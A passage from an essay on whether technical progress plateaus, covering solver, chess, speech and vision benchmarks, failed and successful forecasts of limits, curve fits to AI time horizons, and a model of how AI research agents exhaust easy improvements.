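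Bixby compared two versions only on problems that at least one of them could solve, so harder problems entered the comparison as the software improved, and his product does not describe any fixed set of problems. But a direct test of the old version against the new one understates the gain, because solvers have a time limit, here 30,000 seconds. If the new version takes 10 seconds and the old one runs out of time, the test can record a gain of at most 3,000×, even if the old version would have needed a year. Lodi also found that the share of problems solved within the limit rose from 15% to 67%.

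The 50× speed-up reported by Koch and colleagues leaves out an even larger share of the progress, because it covers only the 105 of 339 test problems that both generations of solver could finish within a day. In the newest collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems, which the new ones solved in 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues could produce an overall speed-up anywhere from 37× to 8,125× by changing the time limit and the penalty for failure.

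They could not say how much each technique had contributed, partly because companies keep the details secret. Techniques also interact. One step that removes variables may allow another to remove more, but when one component is switched off, the others often make up part of the loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the progress as cumulative, with no single technique explaining it. This makes integer programming since 1998 one of the better examples of compounding refinements. The field still shows signs of age, as Koch and colleagues report that each added idea helps a smaller share of problems than before, although every release still brought significant gains.

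Commercial interests complicate the evidence. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that Bixby ran Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, and had a reason to show large gains. In 2018 Gurobi advertised a 2.69-fold lead over CPLEX on 99 problems chosen from a collection of 240, and attributed the result to Mittelmann. Gurobi apologised, but its two main rivals withdrew from Mittelmann's public comparisons, and he then left out Gurobi as well.

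### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver decides whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. From the early 1960s, the standard complete method was DPLL, named after its four inventors. It tries a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) replaced it as the standard. When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it also works out which choices caused it and records a rule against that combination, so it avoids repeating the mistake elsewhere in the search.

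In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the solvers solved.

| Solvers | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| Three new solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
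| Old solvers, problems that at least one solved | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, problems that at least one solved | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better on average than old software on the new computer, though the two combinations tied when the three solvers' results were pooled. The newer software added 111 solved problems on the new computer and 41 on the old one. This resembles the scale-dependent improvements in language models, though the number of problems solved is a rough measure of speed. MapleSat, which won the 2019 contest, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this but suspected that strong tuning to modern hardware might have contributed.

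The same experiment suggests how much came from the switch to CDCL. Donald Knuth has written simple solvers of both kinds in a uniform style, and on the 2019 computer his DPLL solver finished 4 problems and his CDCL solver 98. Other people's refinements to CDCL roughly doubled that number. But refinement also helped the old method a lot. Knuth's DPLL solver finished 45 problems when Fichte and colleagues simplified the formulas before running it.

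The results can't show whether progress has slowed since 2008. MiniSat, a solver from that year, already solved 178 of the 200 problems, so later solvers could solve at most 22 more.

### Chess engines

Chess programs have a stable measure of strength in the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

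$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 80 points gives 61%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* gives the rating of the best engine each year on a list kept by CCRL, a group of volunteers who adjust for differences in their computers' speed. On a single processor, the top rating rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3506 in 2021. The gain was 206 points in the first five years, 174 in the next five and 205 in the last five. Individual years varied from no gain in 2009 to 87 points in 2008. AI Impacts, using another list that goes back to 1984, also found mostly regular progress, with a jump in 2008 worth about four ordinary years.

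Stockfish, the strongest engine in several of these years, improves through Fishtest, which runs test games on volunteers' computers. Developers need many games because most changes make little difference. *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, reports that looking up solved endgames adds 10.55 rating points, with a margin of error of 2.25, after 25,892 games. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about half a million games. Steady rating gains therefore depended on a growing supply of tests, which Erdil and colleagues found rose by 23% a year.

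Until 2020, the chess program Stockfish judged positions with formulas that experts wrote by hand and tuned on Fishtest. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* presented a small neural network as a replacement. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating it all, and the network runs well on an ordinary processor. In 60,000 fast games, the network raised Stockfish's rating by more than 80 Elo points.

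The idea came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developer of a shogi engine had predicted a gain of around 100 points for Stockfish almost a year earlier. The new method replaced one component but kept the search for good moves, so Stockfish still benefited from years of refinements to the search. Stockfish's developers had removed the handwritten formulas entirely by version 16, in 2023.

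Yet the switch is hard to see on the CCRL list, where the top rating rose by 38 points in 2020, about the usual amount. The Stockfish project rates its July 2021 version at least 400 points above its 2016 version, or about 80 points a year, roughly twice the rate on the CCRL list. Strong engines draw more often when they have more time per move, which shrinks rating differences, and the tests also use different opponents. The same innovation can therefore look like a jump in one test and ordinary progress in another.

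### Speech recognition

Speech researchers measure the word error rate. If a recording contains N words, and a system replaces S of them, leaves out D and inserts I that nobody said, the rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Because of the insertions, it can exceed 100%.

By the 1990s the leading speech recognition systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. Researchers had made large advances with these models, but *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines often still made more than ten times as many errors as people, even when the speaker was reading aloud in a quiet room.

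In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard (1995) criticized speech recognition researchers for pursuing only ideas that lowered the error rate. He argued that years of tuning had brought the leading systems to a local minimum, where any small change makes the results worse even though a much better system may exist. Almost any sufficiently new method, he reasoned, would therefore raise the error rate at first, and researchers would drop it. He described one successful line of work that had at one point raised the error rate to 130%. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a longer paper under the same title.

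*Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, described a speech recognition system for news broadcasts that combined a hidden Markov model with a neural network, which helped to identify the sounds. Such hybrids remained a minority approach, and progress on recognizing everyday conversation was slow in the 2000s.

In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a much deeper network in the same role. On recorded phone calls, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Five years later, another Microsoft team reported a rate of about 5.9% on a different set of calls, roughly the same as that of professional transcribers.

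The outcome supports Bourlard's claim that the field needed something new, but only partly supports his explanation of the delay. The 2011 system kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the part that scored sounds, so researchers did not have to give up everything they had tuned. They also had far more computing power than in 1996. On 1996 hardware, deep networks would probably have shown little benefit because they would have taken too long to train. Prejudice against worse early results may have delayed the change, but nobody can say by how many years.

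### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, whose top five guesses for an ImageNet picture included the right label 79.1% of the time. They counted arithmetic operations, so their measure excludes any benefit from faster chips.

| Network | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 4.3× |
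| MobileNet | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet | 44× | 1.8× |

By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have improved chips 11-fold over the same period. EfficientNet needed one twenty-second as many passes through the training images as AlexNet, and half as much arithmetic per pass.

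GoogLeNet contributed the largest share of the gain, just under two-fifths on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown credited the gain to five general techniques, including batch normalisation and choosing a network of the right size for the task. Making an older network smaller improved its efficiency 2.1-fold at this level of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown tested only some of the techniques themselves and relied partly on the inventors' claims for the rest.

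The 44× figure depends on details of the test. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also gave every network except AlexNet a smoother learning-rate schedule, which often made the newer ones look two to four times as efficient. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from that adjustment rather than from better designs.

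However, the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the breakthrough that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that efficiency often improves faster before a system first reaches a new ability than afterwards. Their figure covers the refinement and some smaller ideas that followed a major one.

Their series ends in 2019, shortly before vision transformers began to overtake convolutional networks. Progress continued after that. The estimate that Erdil and colleagues used has efficiency doubling about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, but its method differs too much from that of the earlier series to show that progress sped up. The ConvNeXt experiments later closed the gap between convolutional networks and transformers, so the replacement was less decisive than the one in speech.

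### Whether these fields are typical

People study these fields partly because they progressed. In 2010, advisers to the US president wrote that software gains had vastly exceeded hardware gains in many areas, but their evidence came only from linear solvers.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied a broader sample of 113 families of important algorithms from textbooks. Each family consists of all the exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They searched more than 1,137 papers for improvements. Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone had replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

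The results depend on the size of the problem, because a better algorithm usually saves more on a larger input.

| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress was also far less smooth than in chess or integer programming. The average algorithm family was improved only 1.44 times after its first algorithm, usually by a large amount. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known by then, but the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson could not tell whether researchers had run short of easy improvements, reached mathematical limits or moved on to approximate methods.

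These figures make stagnation look more common than it is in practice, because Sherry and Thompson counted only changes that reduced how fast the worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem. In 1979, for example, Leonid Khachiyan found the first linear programming algorithm that avoids exponential growth even in the worst case. That is a great advance by this criterion, but Bixby says that people quickly stopped using the algorithm for practical work. Most of the refinements that made CPLEX faster would not count, and neither would clause learning, because SAT solvers still take exponential time on the worst formulas.

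The sample is therefore no guide to how often practical refinement stalls. But it shows that exact algorithms don't normally improve steadily over decades, and that the solvers are a poor basis for predicting how a randomly chosen field will progress.

### Compounding, replacement and lasting plateaus

Chess engines have improved for decades without a long plateau, and so has integer programming since 1998. Developers in both fields can improve many parts of their programs separately, and they test each change against a strong current version. Both fields also adopted major ideas as these became available, so their records do not show how far refinement alone would have gone.

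Linear programming in the 1980s and speech recognition in the 2000s fit the view that a stalled field needs a new approach to advance, though the approaches that worked were seldom entirely new. Barrier methods for linear programming drew on earlier work, and deep networks for speech took over a role that smaller networks had filled in the 1990s. Integer programming also moved past a plateau by using ideas published years earlier. Much of the delay in these fields came from adapting known ideas or waiting for computers that could run them.

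Some plateaus have not ended. Methods for building optimal binary search trees, which arrange data for fast lookup, improved from exponential to nearly linear running time by 1971, and Sherry and Thompson found no later exact method whose running time grows more slowly. Mathematicians have proved that no method of sorting by comparing pairs of items can beat the growth rate of merge sort, which dates from the 1940s. Programmers can still make sorting faster on a particular machine.

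## Whether exhaustion can be recognised in advance

Computer scientists know that comparison sorting has reached its limit because mathematicians proved it, but few other claims of exhaustion come with a proof. Engineers usually argue from a physical formula, and forecasters from the shape of a curve. Both have done this long enough for us to check how their claims turned out.

### Optical lithography

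Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned template onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why experts had been announcing the end of this method since 1977, although it still dominated the industry.

The forecasts started from the Rayleigh criterion, a standard formula in optics:

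$$\text{resolution} = k \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

Resolution is the size of the smallest feature a lithography machine can print, so lower is better. It equals k times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture. Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k covers other factors, such as the chemistry of the resist. Around 1978, experts put k at 1 and thought the aperture could not go much above 0.167. With light of 436 nanometres, that gives 2.6 microns (a micron is 1,000 nanometres). They doubted that manufacturers could use wavelengths much below 240 nanometres, which put the limit at 1.44 microns. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, so experts expected one of them to replace light before 1990. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

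The figure of 0.167 looked like physics. A larger lens prints finer features, but the image stays sharp over a shorter distance, called the depth of focus:

$$\text{depth of focus} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}^2}$$

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, to leave a margin for error. If k is 1, the wavelength cancels and the largest aperture that meets this requirement is 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. But the factor of three depended only on how well chipmakers could control their factories at the time. By 1994 the best of them could work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which allows an aperture of 0.5.

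Two other beliefs supported the same figure. The leading machines of the late 1970s focused light with mirrors, which made larger apertures very hard to build. Machines with glass lenses, which could have larger apertures, appeared in 1978, but it became clear only in 1980 that chipmakers would widely accept them. Experts also considered lens-making a mature science, but Nikon and Canon then entered the industry and made a series of advances that Western rivals took years to match. Meanwhile, better resists and tighter process control lowered k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in more controlled conditions.

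| Assumptions | k | Aperture | Wavelength | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 436 nm | 2.6 microns |
| Limit expected around 1978 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 240 nm | 1.44 microns |
| With larger lenses | 1.0 | 0.50 | 240 nm | 0.48 microns |
| With the k of factories in 1994 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 240 nm | 0.38 microns |
| With the best k in controlled conditions | 0.5 | 0.50 | 240 nm | 0.24 microns |

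Shorter wavelengths, the only source of improvement the experts had counted on, contributed a factor of 1.8, while the two quantities they had assumed were constant contributed a factor of 6. By 1994 the expected limit had fallen to about 0.2 microns.

Henderson argues that the experts had refined one design for so long, with the same lenses, resists and customers, that they mistook its current performance for a fixed limit. Asking insiders whether an approach is exhausted may therefore be unreliable, because they know the most about it but may no longer notice their own assumptions. She adds that if X-ray lithography had replaced optical lithography when expected, the Rayleigh criterion would have seemed to explain why. An exhaustion claim can look correct only because people stopped working on the approach, as with Christensen's disk drives.

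Experts in 1994 also wrongly expected a successor to optical lithography within three or four years. Resor (2002), in *Higher NA, complex RET are stretching optical lithography to the limit*, recalled that in 1998 the industry still expected to need a new technology for 0.10-micron features. By 2002, optical machines were ready for 0.09 microns. Resor expected manufacturers to switch to 157-nanometre light for the 2007 chip generation, but they abandoned that wavelength and stayed with 193 nanometres. Flagello, who worked for Nikon, a seller of optical machines, reported in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories were printing features one-twentieth the size of the wavelength, and remarked that nobody had predicted it.

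The formula did have a true limit, because k cannot fall below 0.25 for a dense pattern of lines printed in a single exposure. With 193-nanometre light and the largest aperture in use, 1.35, the narrowest lines are about 36 nanometres wide. Chipmakers got around that limit by splitting one pattern across several exposures. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, entered mass production only around 2019, some forty years after the first forecasts of a successor.

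### Limits to life expectancy

Demographers have also repeatedly predicted limits that were later exceeded. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, 2002) collects predictions of the highest life expectancy a population could reach. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a limit of 64.75 years from the lowest death rates he thought possible. American life expectancy was then about 57, so this may have seemed generous. But Dublin had no figures for New Zealand, where women had already passed his limit. Later experts set higher limits, and on average some country exceeded each one about five years after it was published.

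Oeppen and Vaupel found that the highest female life expectancy in any country had risen in a nearly straight line since 1840, by almost three months a year. It went from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Before 1950 most of the gains came from fewer deaths among the young, but later gains came increasingly from longer survival after 65. An expert who looked only at infant deaths could have correctly concluded that little improvement was left there and still been wrong to expect life expectancy to level off.

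Oeppen and Vaupel suggested that record life expectancy might reach 100 in about six decades, but so far it has risen more slowly than that. Life expectancy for Japanese women was about 87 in 2024, when the old trend would have put the record above 90. Experts who announced limits were repeatedly wrong, but extending a 160-year trend was not a reliable way to predict the record either.

### Predictions that came true

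Some engineers have predicted limits correctly. Henderson mentions the historian Edward Constant, who studied the origins of the jet engine and introduced the term "presumptive anomaly". He meant a case in which scientific theory implies that a technology will fail under future conditions, although it still works well. In the 1930s, propeller aircraft with piston engines were setting new speed records. But aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would lose efficiency as their tips approached the speed of sound. A tip moves forward with the aircraft while it also circles the hub, so its speed is

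$$v_{\text{tip}} = \sqrt{v_{\text{forward}}^2 + v_{\text{rotation}}^2}$$

If a propeller aircraft flies at 200 metres per second (about 450 mph) and its propeller tips circle at 250, the tips move through the air at 320 metres per second, which is faster than the speed of sound at an altitude of 6,000 metres (about 316). Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany therefore worked on jet engines before propeller aircraft had stopped improving. In 1939 a German piston aircraft reached 469 mph. Fifty years later the record for piston aircraft was 528 mph, and a jet had exceeded 2,000 mph.

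Another correct prediction concerned Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, a chip of a given area uses no more power. For about thirty years this let manufacturers make chips faster without making them much hotter. Dennard and his colleagues also pointed out that leakage, the current that flows when a transistor is off, would not shrink in the same way. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of control voltage to cut its current tenfold, so switching off reduces the current by a factor of at most 100,000 in a transistor that switches on at 0.3 volts, and about 300 in one that switches on at 0.15 volts. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor.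 Clock speeds levelled off at around 4 GHz a few years later.

Both predictions rested on quantities that no supplier or customer could change. The speed of sound at a given altitude is fixed, and the 60 millivolts depends only on temperature and physical constants. The lithography forecasts also used a law of physics, but they combined it with figures for the lenses and factories of the day. LeCun's argument against language models had a similar weakness. His formula was valid, but it assumed that a model could never recover from an error.

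The correct predictions were also narrow. Aircraft kept getting faster after propellers reached their limit, and manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on a chip after clock speeds stalled, so either prediction would have been wrong as a forecast for the whole field.

A useful check on an exhaustion claim is therefore to ask, for each of its assumptions, who could change it. The check can fail, since an expert in 1978 might have sincerely answered that nobody could build a larger lens. These two arguments are also famous partly because they turned out to be right, so they are little evidence of how often such arguments work.

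### Why a curve gives little warning

Without a known mechanism, people have to judge from past results. If an area follows an S-curve of the logistic kind, its proportional growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

where x is the level of performance, L the ceiling and k the growth rate at the start. When x is a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than it would be without a ceiling. The slowdown becomes obvious only when most of the growth in percentage terms has already happened.

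The table shows three curves that pass through the same point today. In all three, k corresponds to a doubling every four months when the ceiling is far away.

| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 0.0156 | 0.0158 | 0.0173 |
| One year ago | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In one year | 8 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| In two years | 64 | 39 | 8.8 |

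The past values differ by at most 11%, while the forecasts for two years ahead differ by a factor of seven. Measurements of AI are rarely accurate enough to detect an 11% difference. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

### Curves fitted to METR's time horizons

METR estimates the time horizons of AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

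Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

That comparison favours the logistic curve. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models, because a 20% error adds about 1,000 to the sum for a horizon of 160 minutes but almost nothing for a horizon of a few seconds. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal proportional errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They say that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

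They also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. They estimated the inflection points as November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing quickly until the last inflection point and then levels off. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens unless another breakthrough arrives.

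The single logistic curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so an inflection around June 2025, when METR's estimates for new models were between one and a half and two hours, implies a ceiling of three to four hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, which raised some estimates, but GPT-5's rose only from about 2.3 hours to 3.6.

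Growth was also well above the seven-month exponential, and so above what the two-part model predicted. Moving the model's last inflection point to a later date could rescue it, but doing so every year would be the kind of patching that Lakatos associated with a degenerating programme. The model's main prediction, a plateau after mid-2026, is hard to test with METR's current tasks because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

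Other papers fitted fewer kinds of curve. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted only an exponential to data from ten GPT models and extended it to the end of 2030. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential explained 87% of the variation and a hyperbola 82%. The fits were nearly equal, but the forecasts were very different because the hyperbola reaches infinity on a finite date.

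The unit of measurement can also create bends in a trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. The tasks alone could have caused a slowdown after that, yet horizons kept growing. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

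### Claims that AI had hit a wall

In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger networks would not become reliable or understand what they read, and that the field needed to combine them with systems that manipulate symbols. In November 2024 other news organisations joined Bloomberg in reporting that large new models had disappointed their developers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes GPT-5's gains over its predecessor as marginal and says the launch revived fears that progress was stalling.

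The Epoch Capabilities Index is one way to check what followed. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so it can still track progress after any one test reaches its ceiling. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, and the yearly rates are calculated from the release dates.

| Period | Change in index | Points per year |
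|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 125.8 → 142.3 | 10 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 142.3 → 150 | 11 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150 → 167 | 16 |

The differences between the rates depend partly on which models start and end each period. Epoch AI's fit gives a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither the period rates nor the fit shows a plateau after the 2024 reports or the release of GPT-5. But the index has no natural unit, so a one-point gain at 160 may not be the same improvement as a one-point gain at 130.

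FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, shows a larger change. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Between those results, Epoch AI corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't explain most of such a large difference.

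GPT-5's reception shows how release schedules affect these judgements. OpenAI had released o3, another strong model, only four months earlier, so GPT-5 looked like a small step, although it scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the index. When companies release improvements every few months, people can be disappointed more often, even if the yearly rate of improvement is unchanged.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) used figures to argue that AI progress had hit a wall. The yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But the best models were scoring around 90% by then, so another 16-point gain was impossible.

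Claims of rapid progress need the same scrutiny. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* describes AI as "accelerating, not plateauing" and reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that leading models had seen some of the test's problems during training, so memorisation may explain part of the rise.

### One method or the whole field

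Most of these claims that AI had hit a wall are more plausible as claims about one method. Marcus was wrong if he meant that neural networks would stop improving. His narrower argument, that size alone would not make them reliable, is still defensible, because much of the later progress came from new kinds of training and from tools such as code execution. The 2024 reports were about pre-training, and developers soon made large gains with reinforcement learning. Sutskever has drawn the same distinction.

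The distinction also makes the claims harder to refute. If every advance counts as a new method, anyone can claim that the old method had reached its limit. To make a useful claim about a method, a researcher has to state in advance what the method includes and how much improvement is left. For pre-training, Gwern's criterion, that a model falls short of the scaling law, would work, but the companies that could apply it rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

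The next claim that AI research has hit a wall could be right even though many earlier ones were wrong. Demographers who predicted limits to life expectancy were wrong for decades before the record began to fall behind its trend. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian that there was a clear possibility of hitting a wall, though Landymore also quotes him as saying that continued progress was more likely.

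### Forecasts still open in late 2026

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists twelve conclusions from the report of November 2026. One is that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, so research is moving towards reasoning and letting models compute for longer before they answer. Another is that if the present pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

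The two conclusions are compatible, since one concerns a method and the other the field. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, is stronger, but her article also reports that the panel expects better algorithms and smaller models to drive further progress. Panels of this kind have misjudged limits before. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, describes a 2021 report, apparently the previous edition, that expressed doubt that AI would acquire common-sense reasoning. According to the article, language models have refuted that doubt.

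The limit on compute is mainly financial. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At those rates, the cost of the largest training run rises about 3.4-fold a year, or 38-fold in three years. Compute can't keep growing this fast unless revenue keeps up with the cost or chips get cheaper much faster. Both could change, as lenses and resists did in lithography, so it is uncertain when growth must slow. It is also uncertain when data will limit growth, because developers have already found ways to get more out of the same web text.

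The philosopher Toby Ord has forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argued that the gains reinforcement learning could deliver for little extra compute were nearly exhausted. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. His argument is about compute, so it could be right even if researchers still have plenty of ideas.

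His forecast needs a measure and a threshold before anyone can score it. If the Epoch index has been rising by 14 points a year, a gain of 7 in 2027 would be a clear slowdown, but a gain of 12 might be within the noise. Even a clear slowdown could have other causes. Nguyen and Fithian note that by the summer of 2026, proposals to slow AI development had reached the front pages of American newspapers. If governments or companies acted on them, the index would flatten even if researchers still had money and ideas.

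## How AI research agents change the returns to refinement

An AI research agent is a program built around a language model that edits code, runs experiments and chooses what to try next. Agents let developers run small experiments with little human effort. That could prolong compounding, because developers can look for gains of half a percent that would not be worth a person's time. It could also use up an area's easy gains sooner and leave people with only the hard ones.

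### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare the improvements left in an area to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple. A robot picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lower branches. The share of improvements that remains is

$$\text{remaining} = q\,e^{-s_H x_H - s_A x_A} + (1-q)\,e^{-s_H x_H}$$

where q is the share that agents can find at all, x_H and x_A are the spending on people and on agents, and s_H and s_A are how fast each finds improvements per unit of spending. The first term covers the improvements within the agents' reach, which both look for. The second covers those that only people can find.

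Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and search four times as fast per dollar as people, so that q is 0.6, s_H is 1 and s_A is 4. The first dollar spent on an agent finds 2.4 times as much as a dollar spent on a person (0.6 × 4). This advantage shrinks as the agent uses up what it can reach, and it disappears when spending on agents gets to

$$x_A = \frac{1}{s_A}\ln\frac{q\,(s_A - s_H)}{(1-q)\,s_H} = \frac{\ln 4.5}{4} \approx 0.38$$

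At that point 53% of the improvements are left, made up of 40% that agents can't find and 13% that they can but that have become too scarce to be worth the search. The best plan is to spend the rest of the budget on people.

| Spending | Improvements left |
|---|---|
| 0.38 on people | 69% |
| 0.38 on agents | 53% |
| 0.75 on people | 47% |
| 0.75 on agents | 43% |
| 0.38 on agents, then 0.38 on people | 37% |
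| Unlimited spending on agents alone | 40% |

The first 0.38 spent on agents removes 47 percentage points, and the second 0.38 removes only 10. Cunningham and Shetty therefore warn against adding up agents' work. In their loose estimates, an agent in March 2026 could contribute from a week to a month of professional labour to an already optimised program. Running the agent twice would not double that contribution.

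In this model, agents use up the easy gains sooner. People still find 63% of the remaining improvements per unit spent on them, so they are no less productive in proportional terms, but they find fewer in absolute terms because fewer remain.

A better agent makes it worthwhile to use agents again. If the next model can reach 80% of the improvements instead of 60%, and developers run it straight after the first, the best plan would use it to cut the share of improvements still to be found from 53% to 27% before people become better value again. Agents then contribute in steps, one per generation of models. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, because companies release models often, people's discoveries give agents new things to adjust, and agents also help people with their own work.

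Most earlier models of AI research treat AI either as a multiplier on people's productivity or as a cheap supply of extra researchers. Both treat research effort as a single quantity and don't distinguish shallow improvements from deep ones. If AI simply doubled the speed at which people search, spending 0.75 on them would leave 22% of the improvements, and no share would stay out of reach. One way to test whether some share is out of an agent's reach is to keep spending money on the agent and see whether its gains flatten out.

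### What agents have found so far

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on his nanochat code for about two days, in a project called autoresearch. Each training run took about five minutes on one chip. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 (3%), which together made training to the level of GPT-2 about 11% faster, an average of about half a percent for each change kept.

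Karpathy had already tuned this program himself, so the agent found gains that an expert had missed. He said the gains were real and additive. But most came from adjusting existing settings, and some came only from changing the random seed, which suggests luck contributed a little. He did not consider the work novel research.

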